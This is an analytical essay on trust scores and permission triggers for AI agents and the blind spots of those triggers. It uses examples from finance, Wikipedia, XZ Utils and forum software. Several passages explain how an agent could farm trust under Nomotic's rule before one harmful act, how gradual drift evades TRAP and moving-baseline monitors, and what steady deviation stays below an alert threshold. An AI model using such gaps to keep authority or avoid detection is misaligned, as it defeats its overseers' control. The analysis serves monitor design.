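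Friedman and Resnick consider two other solutions. An entry fee lets a community trust newcomers straight away, but it keeps out people who would gain little from joining. A "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier gives each person a single permanent name in each community without revealing who they are. For AI agents, such an identifier would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can run any number of agents.

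Gatta and colleagues also examine a thief that keeps its old name. Keeping the name can make theft more attractive, because a single bad rating may barely affect a long record. Suppose a provider's level and maturity are both 0.9, and each new rating has a weight of one tenth. If the provider steals and receives the worst possible rating, its level falls to 0.81 while its maturity rises slightly. Under the paper's formulas, it loses only about 5 per cent of its business. In their simulations, theft is generally profitable in fewer situations if the thief has to restart from nothing.

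A forced restart deters theft in this model, while free name changes encourage cheating in Friedman and Resnick's. The two results are compatible because a new name helps an offender whose old name has become worthless but hurts one whose old name would still attract business. In both models, the deterrent is the income an offender loses before regaining its standing.

### Deposits

An operator can add to that loss by requiring a deposit that the party forfeits if it misbehaves, which is called staking. In the example with $10,000 a week and β at 0.90, suppose the owner must deposit $1,000, and tying up that money costs $30 a week. Honesty is then worth $5,700 and theft $5,551, so the owner stays honest.

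Deposits cost honest providers money, which can weaken the effect. If the money could earn a lot elsewhere, a larger deposit can make theft relatively more tempting for the busiest providers. Under the assumptions of Gatta and colleagues, a larger deposit never turns an honest provider into a thief. They warn that deposits could backfire if they are so large that their cost exceeds the fee, but they do not analyse that case.

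A larger deposit can also lower the quality of honest work, because it makes extra business less profitable and gives a provider less reason to work for it. A high rating has a similar effect in the model, because a provider that already has one gains little new business by improving it. A longer record has the opposite effect, because it makes each improvement in the rating worth more.

### When violations cost more than successes earn

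Many scoring rules make trust slower to gain than to lose. Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, the documentation for software that governs AI agents, describes a system in which an agent starts with a trust score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each successful action adds 0.01, and each violation subtracts 0.05. The documentation claims that this prevents "trust farming", in which an agent rapidly performs low-risk actions to build trust for a single high-risk one.

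The rule does penalise an agent that breaks rules very often. If p is the share of actions that are violations, the score holds level when

0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.05 × p, so p = 1/6

An agent that commits one violation in every six actions therefore keeps the same score, and one that violates less often gains trust. An agent that commits one violation in every ten actions gains 0.04 over those ten, so its score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in 50 actions, five of which are violations.

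Nomotic justifies the ratio by arguing that one serious violation can do more harm than fifty successful actions prevent. That would support a ratio of at least fifty to one. At fifty to one, the score would stay level for an agent that commits one violation in every 51 actions. To stop an agent that violates once in 1,000 actions from gaining trust, a violation would have to lower the score by as much as 999 successes raise it. A safe agent would then need 999 clean actions to recover from one false alarm.

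No ratio of penalty to reward prevents trust farming, because an agent building trust for one harmful act commits no violations beforehand. Under Nomotic's rule, 21 successes take a new agent's trust score above 0.7, where the software starts to resolve borderline cases in the agent's favour. The penalty comes only after the harmful act, and only if someone or something recognises it as a violation. If the software allows the act and nothing else flags it, the agent may gain 0.01 for completing it. If a person later revokes the approval, the agent loses 0.05, which it can regain with five easy actions.

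The consequences are limited in this system because, by default, trust can shift the software's main score for an action by only 10 per cent either way. The same rule would be more dangerous if a trust score above 0.7 let an agent make payments. A penalty deters a single abuse only if the agent would lose more from the drop in trust than it would gain from the abuse, and trust that can be earned with five easy actions is worth very little.

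### Wikipedia's 500 edits

Wikipedia grants some editing rights automatically. An account becomes "extended confirmed" once it is at least 30 days old and has made at least 500 edits, according to Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection. It can then edit articles that are closed to newer accounts. Wikipedia's page on user access levels also lists rights that users must request.

Removing a stray comma adds as much to the edit count as rewriting an article from good sources. At one trivial edit a minute, a person could reach 500 in a little over eight hours. Their record would be accurate, but it would contain almost no evidence of how they would handle an article on a bitter political dispute.

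Wikipedia's guideline on gaming the system forbids deliberately misusing a policy or process for personal advantage, which would cover making hundreds of pointless edits to gain access. Enforcing this takes judgment, because a helpful newcomer may also begin with small edits, such as correcting commas, and the threshold itself does not distinguish between the two.

The 30-day wait makes a banned account slower to replace, whatever the edits contain, but someone who registers ten accounts on the same day can wait for all of them at once. In May 2025, Wikipedia's editors discussed a proposal to extend the wait to 90 days while keeping the 500-edit requirement (*Extended confirmed definition*, 2025). A longer wait would delay new accounts further and give other editors more time to notice a suspicious pattern, but it would not make a trivial edit any more informative.

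A crude threshold is easier to defend on Wikipedia than for an agent with access to a bank account, because Wikipedia edits are public and other editors can undo a bad one in seconds. If an account misuses its new rights, the damage usually lasts only until someone notices.

### XZ Utils

The abuse was much more serious with XZ Utils, free data-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent a first fix to the project's mailing list in October 2021, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes more than two years of diligent, effective work under that name.

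The Intercept (2024) reported that Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer alongside the project's founder, Lasse Collin, and could then add code without anyone else's approval. The attacker used this authority to install a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The backdoor, which came to light in 2024, affected a program for logging in to machines remotely on systems including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora.

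A person granted the authority, so no score or trigger was involved. Jia Tan's record was also not the only influence on that decision. CyberScoop describes two other personas who criticised Collin for slow updates, apparently to get Jia Tan accepted as a maintainer. The case still shows that a party that means harm can build a long record of useful work. A behaviour score based on those contributions would probably, and correctly, have been high.

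The model in *Tempting the Agent* helps explain why the threat of losing a reputation did not prevent the attack. There was no sign that Jia Tan depended on future income from the project, and the name was easy to abandon, so the attacker had little to lose from exposure beyond the time already invested. But access to many computers could have been extremely valuable. If the attacker planned the backdoor from the start, the good work was part of the work needed to carry it out.

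### When a long record does discipline

The main objection to this is that most parties with a good record do not misuse it. A seller with thousands of satisfied customers has a lot to lose, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that a valuable reputation gives agents a powerful economic incentive to act reliably. Friedman and Resnick describe supporting evidence from eBay, where users went out of their way to collect positive comments and avoid negative ones. Two studies suggested that negative comments lowered a seller's prices for at least some products.

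The incentive also affected what went into the record. One eBay buyer reported that after a mishap, the seller sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. The buyer was better off, but later customers would not have learned about the mishap.

The objection is right when honest work under the permission is worth more to a party than a single abuse followed by a fresh start. This is usually true of a software vendor with a known legal identity, years of expected revenue and customers who audit its agents, but it may not be true of an anonymous owner who can launch a replacement agent the same afternoon. The threat of a lost reputation also does little to deter abuse that nobody is likely to notice or trace to the party responsible, and it can't make an honest party competent at work it has never done.

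The condition can also stop holding without any change in the record. A vendor that is about to close has little future income left to protect. If the vendor sells an agent's account, or a thief takes the account over, the new controller gets the authority without having built the record and may not care about preserving it. Raising an agent's limits also increases what it could steal, so the operator has to repeat the comparison at each promotion.

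## Slow decline, sudden drops and the memory of the rule

A trigger can leave an agent with too much authority even if the agent's behaviour score is perfectly accurate. Every trigger also needs a rule for when a change in the score should change permissions, and that rule can miss some changes.

A level trigger acts when the score is below a threshold. A rate trigger acts when the score has fallen by more than a set amount since the last measurement. Suppose an agent is scored weekly and its score falls from 80 to 40. A level trigger set at 50 demotes the agent however long the fall takes. A rate trigger set at 10 points demotes the agent if the whole fall happens in one week, but does nothing if the score loses 5 points a week for eight weeks.

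Heat detectors in fire alarms come in both kinds. A fixed-temperature detector typically goes off at about 136°F (58°C), while a rate-of-rise detector goes off when the air warms by roughly 12 to 15°F a minute. If a fire warms a 70°F room by 10°F a minute, the air reaches 136°F in about seven minutes but never warms fast enough to set off the rate-of-rise detector. Rate-of-rise detectors can also give false alarms. Electrical Contractor's *Feel the Heat* advises against installing one next to an air-conditioning vent, where the air warms quickly each time the cooling stops. Many detectors therefore combine the two.

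### A rule that reacts only to sharp falls

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule for AI agents called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. It promotes agents slowly and demotes them immediately, but only when their score drops sharply. At regular intervals, software calculates a score called readiness from three numbers between 0 and 1:

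readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Five edges, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide readiness into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. A readiness of 0.52 is above three of the edges, so it supports level 3. An agent starts at the level that its readiness supports. After that, the software goes through three cases in order at each interval:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops straight to the level that its readiness now supports, unless it is already at or below that level.
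2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top edge of the agent's current level, the interval counts towards promotion. Three such intervals in a row raise the agent by one level.
3. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is and the count goes back to zero.

The count also resets to zero after a sharp fall or a promotion. No agent can earn promotion to level 5, because that requires a readiness of 0.85 and the formula's maximum is 0.80.

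Only the first case can lower an agent's level, so a slow decline never does. The table follows an agent whose readiness falls from 0.52 to 0.22 in five equal steps and then stays there. For comparison, it includes a symmetric rule that Shihab and colleagues also tested. This rule promotes agents as TRAP does, and demotes them one level after their readiness has been more than 0.05 below the bottom edge of their level for three intervals in a row.

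| Interval | Readiness | Level that readiness supports | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Readiness falls by 0.06 at each step, which is less than 0.10, so TRAP leaves the agent at level 3. If readiness had fallen from 0.52 to 0.22 in a single interval, TRAP would have moved the agent to level 1 at once. At 0.09 per interval, readiness could fall from 0.52 to −0.20, the lowest possible value, in eight intervals without a demotion. It could not fall any further after that, so TRAP could not demote the agent until its readiness had recovered and then dropped sharply.

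Shihab and colleagues measured how long this excess authority lasts in a simulation. They generated 100 artificial histories of 100 intervals each, in which conditions get worse at interval 40 and begin to recover at interval 60. In the original version, readiness falls by about 0.31 on average in one interval. The researchers then spread the same fall over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness supported:

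| Length of the fall | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP was by far the best rule when the fall was abrupt, but when the fall was gradual it did about as badly as never changing levels. It demoted agents in only 4 of the 300 gradual cases, where a single step happened to exceed 0.10. TRAP's figures improve as the fall gets slower only because readiness takes longer to drop below the agent's level.

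The symmetric rule does equally well at every speed of decline, but its delay is long even when the fall is abrupt. It lowers an agent one level at a time, and its 0.05 margin can prevent the last demotion. For example, an agent at level 1 whose readiness settles at 0.18 should be at level 0, but the rule demotes it only if its readiness falls below 0.15.

After an abrupt fall, agents also got their first promotion sooner under TRAP, 10.7 intervals into the recovery instead of 17.1. This is probably less of an advantage than it seems, because TRAP had often moved agents to a lower level than the symmetric rule had, and promotion from a lower level is easier. An agent needs a readiness of 0.25 to move up from level 0 but 0.40 to move up from level 1.

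The simulation is limited evidence about real systems. Its signals are synthetic, all 100 histories come from one stream of random numbers, no real agent took part, and the six levels carry no actual permissions. The researchers chose the thresholds without calibrating them, and "excess" means only more authority than the readiness score supports, not more harm. But the blind spot follows directly from the rule, so it does not depend on the simulation. The simulation adds an estimate of how long the excess lasts, which could be quite different with real data.

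Some rules are slow to react to sudden drops instead. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes a scheme for the tools that agents use in telecoms networks. One event can move a tool down by only one state. By default, a tool needs a score of 80 to be trusted and loses all trust below 20, but a tool whose score fell from 90 to 10 in a single event would have to pass through the states in between. This limits the damage from one faulty reading, but it also gives more time to act to a tool that an attacker has just taken over.

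### The same condition, different authority

TRAP carries an agent's level over from one interval to the next, so two agents in the same condition can have different authority because of their pasts. This is called path dependence. To measure it, Shihab and colleagues picked 50 conditions with readiness between 0.484 and 0.548 and constructed histories that ended in each of them. In every condition, the agent's level could differ by three depending on its history. In one example, two agents had a trust of 0.68, a stability of 0.76 and a risk of 0.16, which gives a readiness of 0.536, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3.

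The researchers built these histories to find large differences, so the result does not show how often such differences would arise. In ordinary simulated runs, about half of the recurring conditions occurred at two or more levels. This is partly because agents stayed at one level for a long time.

Some of the gap would also close by itself. If readiness stayed at 0.536, TRAP's published algorithm would raise the agent at level 0 to level 2 within six intervals. The agent would then stay there, because promotion to level 3 requires a readiness of 0.55. The other agent would stay at level 3 indefinitely, so the two would remain one level apart in identical conditions.

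There is a good case for considering an agent's past readings as well as its current one. Suppose two agents both have a readiness of 0.54 today, but over the past year one averaged 0.60 and the other 0.45. If each agent has a stable underlying quality and any single reading is noisy, the agent with the higher average is probably safer.

The objection is that the agent with the higher past score is also the one in decline. If agents tend to keep moving in the same direction, the agent that has climbed from 0.45 is likely to do better, yet TRAP tends to give it less authority. Path dependence also makes an agent's level hard to interpret, because an auditor who knows only that an agent is at level 3 cannot tell whether its readiness is 0.60 or 0.10.

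Using history is therefore not a fault in itself, but TRAP stores only the agent's level, its last readiness score and a count of up to two qualifying intervals. An agent that has had a readiness of 0.54 for a year and one that slid to 0.54 last month can both be at level 3. An operator could test whether the inherited level is worth keeping by comparing agents with the same present score. If those with higher levels do not cause fewer incidents, their extra authority is not justified.

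*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a stricter principle, that current evidence must continue to justify an agent's authority. Old evidence still counts if it is valid and applies to present conditions. For example, if a company has tested a trading agent only in calm markets, those tests no longer apply when the market is severely disrupted. The agent's limits should then shrink, even though the agent has not changed.

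Shajari also deals with approvals that are no longer justified by the time they are used. Suppose software approves a trade and puts it in a queue, and the agent's limit falls before the trade goes through. In Shajari's design, the agent's authority has a version number that goes up whenever that authority changes. Each approval records the number current when it was issued, so the last checkpoint can reject the outdated trade. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

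The score itself can also hold history. In AgentCap, Suresh and Gao remove 30 per cent of an agent's trust after an anomaly and restore it slowly, so recent events count for more than older ones. A new agent with one anomaly and 79 normal calls ends with a trust score of 0.80 if the anomaly comes first, but 0.64 if it comes last. Unlike TRAP's carried level, this memory fades as the agent keeps working.

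### Hysteresis

Hysteresis, such as AWS's five-point margin between promotion and demotion, deliberately makes an agent's level depend on its previous level as well as its current score. The *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) also uses it, moving an agent from "Safe" to "Watch" when its score is 85 or lower and back only when it is 88 or higher. If the score falls below 50, the software stops the agent and a person has to confirm its return.

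Suppose an agent's true score is a steady 86.5, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. With a single threshold at 86.5, measurement error alone would make the agent change state about 50 times in 100 checks. With thresholds at 85 and 88, it would change state about 7 times.

If the error has a fixed maximum, hysteresis can stop the switching completely. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for scientific research, derives a limit on the number of switches from a rule with two thresholds. If errors never exceed 1 point, an agent can enter "Watch" only if its true score is 86 or lower and can leave only if it is 87 or higher, so an agent with a steady score cannot do both. If errors can reach 2 points, a true score of 86.5 can produce readings of 84.5 and 88.5, so switching can resume. To prevent this, the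 gap between the thresholds must be more than twice the largest error.

However, a wider gap makes mistakes last longer. Suppose an agent under TRAP is at level 3 and its readiness is usually 0.52. If its readiness drops to 0.41 for a single interval, TRAP moves it to level 2. When its readiness returns to 0.52, the agent stays at level 2 for as long as it performs normally, because promotion needs three intervals at 0.55 or more. A wide gap also lets an agent keep authority that its present score would no longer earn.

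Waiting too long can bring back the swings that hysteresis is meant to prevent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that when agents react to one another, a long delay can turn each correction into another swing, so designers need to avoid gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. It treats applying this control theory to AI agents as a hypothesis.

Discourse, a program for running online forums, uses hysteresis with human users. Members who reach trust level 3 can rename and recategorise other people's topics. To qualify, they must by default have visited on 50 of the last 100 days and met several other requirements. According to Discourse's explanation of trust levels, members lose the level only if they fall below about 90 per cent of the requirements, or about 45 days for visits. New level 3 members also have a 14-day grace period, which Discourse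 (2018) introduced to avoid constant promotion and demotion. Levels 1 and 2 are permanent unless staff intervene.

Because the rule counts visits over the last 100 days, a short absence can affect a member's level for months. A member who visits every other day has 50 visits. A two-week holiday reduces that to 43, which is low enough to lose the level. If the member then resumes visiting every other day, the total will not return to 50 for about 100 days, when the holiday has dropped out of the window. Visiting every day instead would restore it in about two weeks.

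In a forum thread titled *User rank should be a little more forgiving and give more insight*, a user complained about this volatility and suggested requiring visits on 60 per cent of days for promotion but only 40 per cent to keep the level. The member returning from holiday would then have kept the level, but so would a member who had permanently cut back to 43 visits. That does little harm on a forum, where the worst likely result is some badly named topics.

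### When the baseline moves

A level trigger can also miss a slow decline if its score measures drift from a moving baseline. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's actions are writes, and the share rises by one percentage point each week. A monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four and raises an alert if the difference exceeds 5 points. The difference is always 2.5 points, so the monitor never raises an alert. After a year, 62 per cent of the agent's actions are writes. With a baseline fixed at the original 10 per cent, the monitor would have raised an alert in week 6.

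This problem is often called a creeping baseline. Updating the baseline makes the drift score measure recent change, so a level trigger that uses the score works much like a rate trigger and can also miss a slow decline. The monitor in Microsoft's 2026 specification is vulnerable to this problem because it compares an agent's last hour with the previous month.

Even a sudden change can stop triggering alerts. If the share of writes jumps from 10 to 20 per cent and stays there, the difference from the baseline is 10 points in the first week, then 7.5, 5, 2.5 and finally zero. An operator who misses the early alerts gets no later ones, although the agent is still behaving differently. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same weakness in network security, where tools such as Wazuh and OpenSearch may become less sensitive to prolonged suspicious activity.

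Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually moved from safe tools to riskier ones without ever breaking a rule. Safe tools fell from 75 to 15 per cent of its choices. A drift score with a moving baseline rose to 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end of the run at step 299, although the agent was still moving away from its original behaviour. A trigger set at 0.30 would have flagged the agent at step 261 but not at step 299.

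Fernandez argues for a baseline frozen when the agent is first approved, but the experiment is weaker evidence for that solution. The score with the frozen baseline kept rising but ended at only 0.217, above the other score in just one of three scenarios. In that scenario, the agent passed tasks through increasingly long chains of other agents. Only the frozen-baseline score measured the length of those chains, so its advantage came largely from that extra information. The two scores also use different formulas, so their values are hard to compare directly.

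A frozen baseline also has a drawback, because a harmless but lasting change in an agent's work keeps the drift score high until someone approves a new baseline. Each approval is another chance to accept a slow decline as normal.

Some monitors instead add up small deviations, so that a persistent problem eventually triggers an alert. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses a running total that fades by 15 per cent at each step, with an alert at 0.65. A steady deviation of 0.11 per step would trigger the alert after 14 steps, but one of 0.09 never would, because the total levels off at 0.60, where each new deviation only replaces what has faded. The highest steady deviation that avoids an alert is 0.0975.

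Even with a fixed baseline, the warning can come too late. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four kinds of simulated robot and tested several detectors that compared the robots' prediction errors with a baseline from before the corruption. The detectors almost never raised an alarm below a certain speed of corruption and almost always did above it. The corruption lasted for at most 700 steps, so a longer run might have revealed slower changes. But one robot, which hops on a single leg, often fell over before any detector responded. At one setting it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. This robot was already unstable and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no corruption. For an agent with write access, the equivalent would be a deletion that happens before the monitor has enough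 data to justify a demotion.

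## When the automatic action changes the score

An automatic action can also change the data used to calculate the score. Suppose an agent often damages records when it writes but makes no mistakes when it reads. If a low score takes away its write access, the mistakes stop and the score rises, although the agent is no safer. The action can also lower the score further. A lender that sees a borrower's credit score fall may demand cash, which leaves the borrower less able to repay anyone else. Sometimes expecting the action is enough to change the score, because people who see it approaching a threshold can act first.

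### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if decisions based on it affect the outcome it forecasts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives traffic prediction as one example. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and fill it.

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining the model, which changes the data again. Retraining may eventually settle at a stable point, where the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. Suppose a company predicts the percentage of its agents that will cause an incident each month, and supervises them more closely when the prediction is higher:

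actual rate = 10 − 0.5 × predicted rate

stable point: p = 10 − 0.5p, so p ≈ 6.7

If the company predicts 10 per cent, close supervision brings the actual rate down to 5. It then predicts 5 and supervises less, and the rate rises to 7.5. Each round halves the distance to 6.7, where the prediction would match the actual rate. If supervision had three times the effect, with 1.5 in place of 0.5, each round would increase the distance and the predictions would swing more and more widely. Perdomo and colleagues work out when retraining converges to a stable point and when that point has nearly the smallest possible error.

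Their framework includes strategic classification, in which parties move across a line to gain a permission, as a special case. But according to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it relies on assumptions that people's responses are smooth, instead of modelling what each party wants. A permission threshold is not smooth, because a tiny change in the score can change an agent's authority completely. Suppose an agent has an 8 per cent chance of causing an incident with full authority and a 2 per cent chance under restrictions, and the company restricts any agent with a prediction above 5 per cent:

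predict 8% → restrict the agent → actual risk is 2%

predict 2% → give full authority → actual risk is 8%

Neither prediction is stable, so a company that retrains every month will keep restricting and releasing the same agent. The company could avoid this by making separate predictions for each level of authority, but it would need data from both levels.

Even a stable prediction can be a bad one. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview with the same main title, compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there do not contradict the model. Suppose a company gives outdated tools to agents that it expects to be unreliable. If an agent fails 20 per cent of its tasks with those tools and 5 per cent with current ones, either figure would come true as a prediction. A company that starts with the higher figure would find no reason in its own data to change it.

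*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily far from the best one, even when it is the only stable point. In another of its examples, retraining converges to a point where the error is a maximum. Checking the score's accuracy after the trigger takes effect might not reveal either problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions are stable if they match the resulting outcomes across a suitable range of groups. An operator can therefore confirm that a score is accurate under the current rule without learning whether another rule would lead to fewer incidents.

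### When a price anticipates a rescue

The agent that a company keeps restricting and releasing has a close parallel in finance. Boards of directors replace chief executives more often when share prices are low, and economists have urged bank regulators to use the prices of banks' shares and bonds to decide when to step in. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows how a price used this way can stop revealing which companies need help.

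Suppose a regulator wants to help every bank worth less than 50 and leave the others alone. Its help makes a bank worth 10 more. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Investors know the condition of each bank and pay what it will be worth after any help.
2. A bank worth 45 by itself will get help, so its price is 55.
3. A bank worth 55 by itself will get no help, so its price is also 55.
4. A regulator that sees only the price has to treat the two banks alike.
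5. If it helps both, the stronger bank is worth 65. If it helps neither, the weaker one is worth 45. In either case, the two prices could not have been equal.

So no set of prices can lead this regulator to the right action for every bank. Without a binding rule, the model has no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, in which dealers stop quoting prices for some banks because they would lose money.

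The regulator can solve the problem with good information of its own. If its estimates are never wrong by 5 or more, it can tell a bank worth 45 from one worth 55 and help only the weaker one. In general, its largest error must be less than half the gain from its help. If the estimates only just meet this condition, the regulator may still intervene too often if it watches share prices, or too rarely if it watches the price of debt.

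A regulator might try to avoid the problem by committing in advance to a trigger, a rule based on the price alone. An equilibrium then exists, and each price corresponds to one condition of the bank. But Bond and colleagues prove that the regulator must depart from its preferred action over a range of bank values at least as wide as the effect of its help, which is 10 in the example. In the model, a better solution is a second market where people bet on whether the regulator will intervene. The price in that market shows how much of the share price comes from expected help, provided everyone can later verify whether the regulator intervened.

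All this depends on the action raising the price. If the regulator instead sells a weak bank's assets in a hurry and shareholders lose money, expectation of the sale lowers the bank's price further, so the price still separates weak banks from strong ones.

Bond and colleagues cite some evidence from real banks. One study found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after an unexpectedly poor result in a regulator's examination, as would be expected if investors thought the regulator would fix the banks' problems. Others found that the price of debt was only weakly related to a bank's risk when government support was more likely. This evidence supports the mechanism but does not show how often it has misled a regulator. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, add that traders may have less reason to act on bad news if they expect the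 government to respond to the price, so the price reflects less of that news.

Most scores for AI agents are averages of past actions, so they cannot reflect an expected demotion the way a share price reflects an expected rescue. The problem could arise if an operator used forecasts instead. For example, an insurer might charge little to cover a dangerous agent because it expects the operator to restrict the agent. If the operator treats the low premium as evidence of safety, it will not restrict the agent.

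### Bonds that convert when the share price falls

Under a proposal for "contingent capital", a bank issues bonds with a market trigger, which turns them into shares and cancels the debt when the bank's share price falls below a set level. Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *Design of Contingent Capital with Stock Price Trigger for Conversion*, point out that the bonds and the shares are claims on the same assets. The share price therefore depends on whether investors expect the bonds to convert, and the conversion depends on the share price.

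Suppose a bank has $900 million left after paying its other debts. It has 100 million shares and $200 million of bonds, which convert into 100 million new shares if the share price falls to $6. If the bonds do not convert, each share is worth $7, which is above the trigger. If they do convert, each share is worth $4.50, which is below it. Whichever outcome investors expect, they will set a share price that brings it about.

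Terms that favour the old shareholders can leave no share price consistent with the conversion rule. Suppose the bank has $750 million and the bonds convert into only 20 million new shares. Without conversion, the share price would be $5.50, which is low enough to require conversion, but with conversion it would be $6.25, which is too high to require it.

Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, concluded that there is a single equilibrium only if investors expect no value to change hands at conversion. In the example, the bondholders would have to get 33.3 million shares, worth $200 million at $6 each. Conversion on those terms could not punish a bank's managers for taking too much risk. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the theorem behind this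 conclusion. In their model, a single equilibrium exists for a wider range of terms, including some that penalise shareholders. The example with prices of $7 and $4.50 covers only one moment, so it shows how two prices can arise but not that they must arise when trading is continuous.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading after a large price movement to give investors time to think. In January 2016 China introduced one for its whole stock market. It depended on a share index, the CSI 300, rather than on anyone's conduct, but investors could anticipate a halt in the same way. A move of 5 per cent from the previous day's close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent stopped it for the rest of the day.

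*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times of the falls. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 1:12 pm. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, and the fall reached 7 per cent at 1:33. On 7 January the index hit the 5 per cent limit at 9:42 am, 12 minutes after the market opened, and the 7 per cent limit at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than 10 per cent of its value.

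Many traders blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who will pay less for shares as a halt approaches, because they can't sell during the halt while news keeps arriving. China's limits were also close together, so after the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop trading until the next day.

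The regulator changed its account of the breaker within days. Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016) reproduces a 5 January statement in which the regulator argued that the breaker had helped to calm the market on its first day. On 7 January its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good, as quoted in Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

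Investors had other reasons to sell. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* mentions a survey showing that Chinese manufacturing had shrunk for the tenth month in a row. The regulator's statement also responded to a rumour that large shareholders would sell more than a trillion yuan of shares when restrictions on their sales ended on 8 January. The regulator called the rumour unrealistic, but people who believed it had a reason to sell before the large shareholders did.

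Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in second-by-second prices of futures on the index, which are contracts to trade at a later date. As the index approached a limit, the chance of a further fall and the ordinary volatility stayed about the same, but sudden jumps in price became more likely. They found no such pattern in a period when the index moved far enough to trigger a circuit breaker but none was in place. Demand for immediate trading also rose near the limits, but the supply of offers to trade did not.

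This is fairly good evidence that some investors rushed, but it comes from two days of crashes. Jian and colleagues also assume that there was no major economic news at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing figures and the rumour about large shareholders. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao likewise conclude that the breaker failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to information.

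Evidence from the United States is divided. Chen and colleagues studied futures on the S&P 500 share index between 2013 and 2020 and found that volatility and trading increased as the market got closer to a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents stock exchanges, examined the four American halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just beforehand.

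The limits in China were probably too tight in any case. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that they would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. The count comes from a market without a breaker, so it cannot show how traders would have behaved with one, but it does show that such large movements were common. American exchanges set their first limit at 7 per cent and close the market at 20 per cent. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports Chen's advice that a more volatile market needs wider limits.

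### Downgrades that lead to further downgrades

An automatic action can also weaken the party it applies to. Many financial contracts let one side demand collateral if the other side's credit rating falls. Collateral is cash or other assets that a creditor can keep if the debtor fails to pay. It protects each creditor that receives it, but it leaves the debtor with less cash to pay everyone else, which can justify another downgrade.

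Suppose a company has $30 billion in cash and must pay $20 billion this month. It can pay comfortably and deserves a good rating. But its contracts allow creditors to demand $15 billion in collateral after a downgrade. If a rating agency downgrades it by mistake and the creditors demand the collateral, the company is $5 billion short and deserves the lower rating, so either rating would turn out to be correct.

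The American insurer AIG had contracts of this kind in 2008. It had sold protection against losses on mortgage-related securities, and had to post more collateral if the securities lost value or its own rating fell. On 15 September all three main rating agencies downgraded it, and Standard & Poor's cut its rating three steps, from AA− to A−. AIG estimated that it would need more than $20 billion at short notice for collateral and for payments on contracts the other side could now end. It could not raise the money privately. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9 per cent stake in the company.

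AIG was already in trouble before the downgrades. Its mortgage investments were losing value, and customers of its securities-lending business were demanding cash. The downgrades reflected a judgment that AIG had become riskier, but under its contracts they also created an immediate need for money, which increased the risk further.

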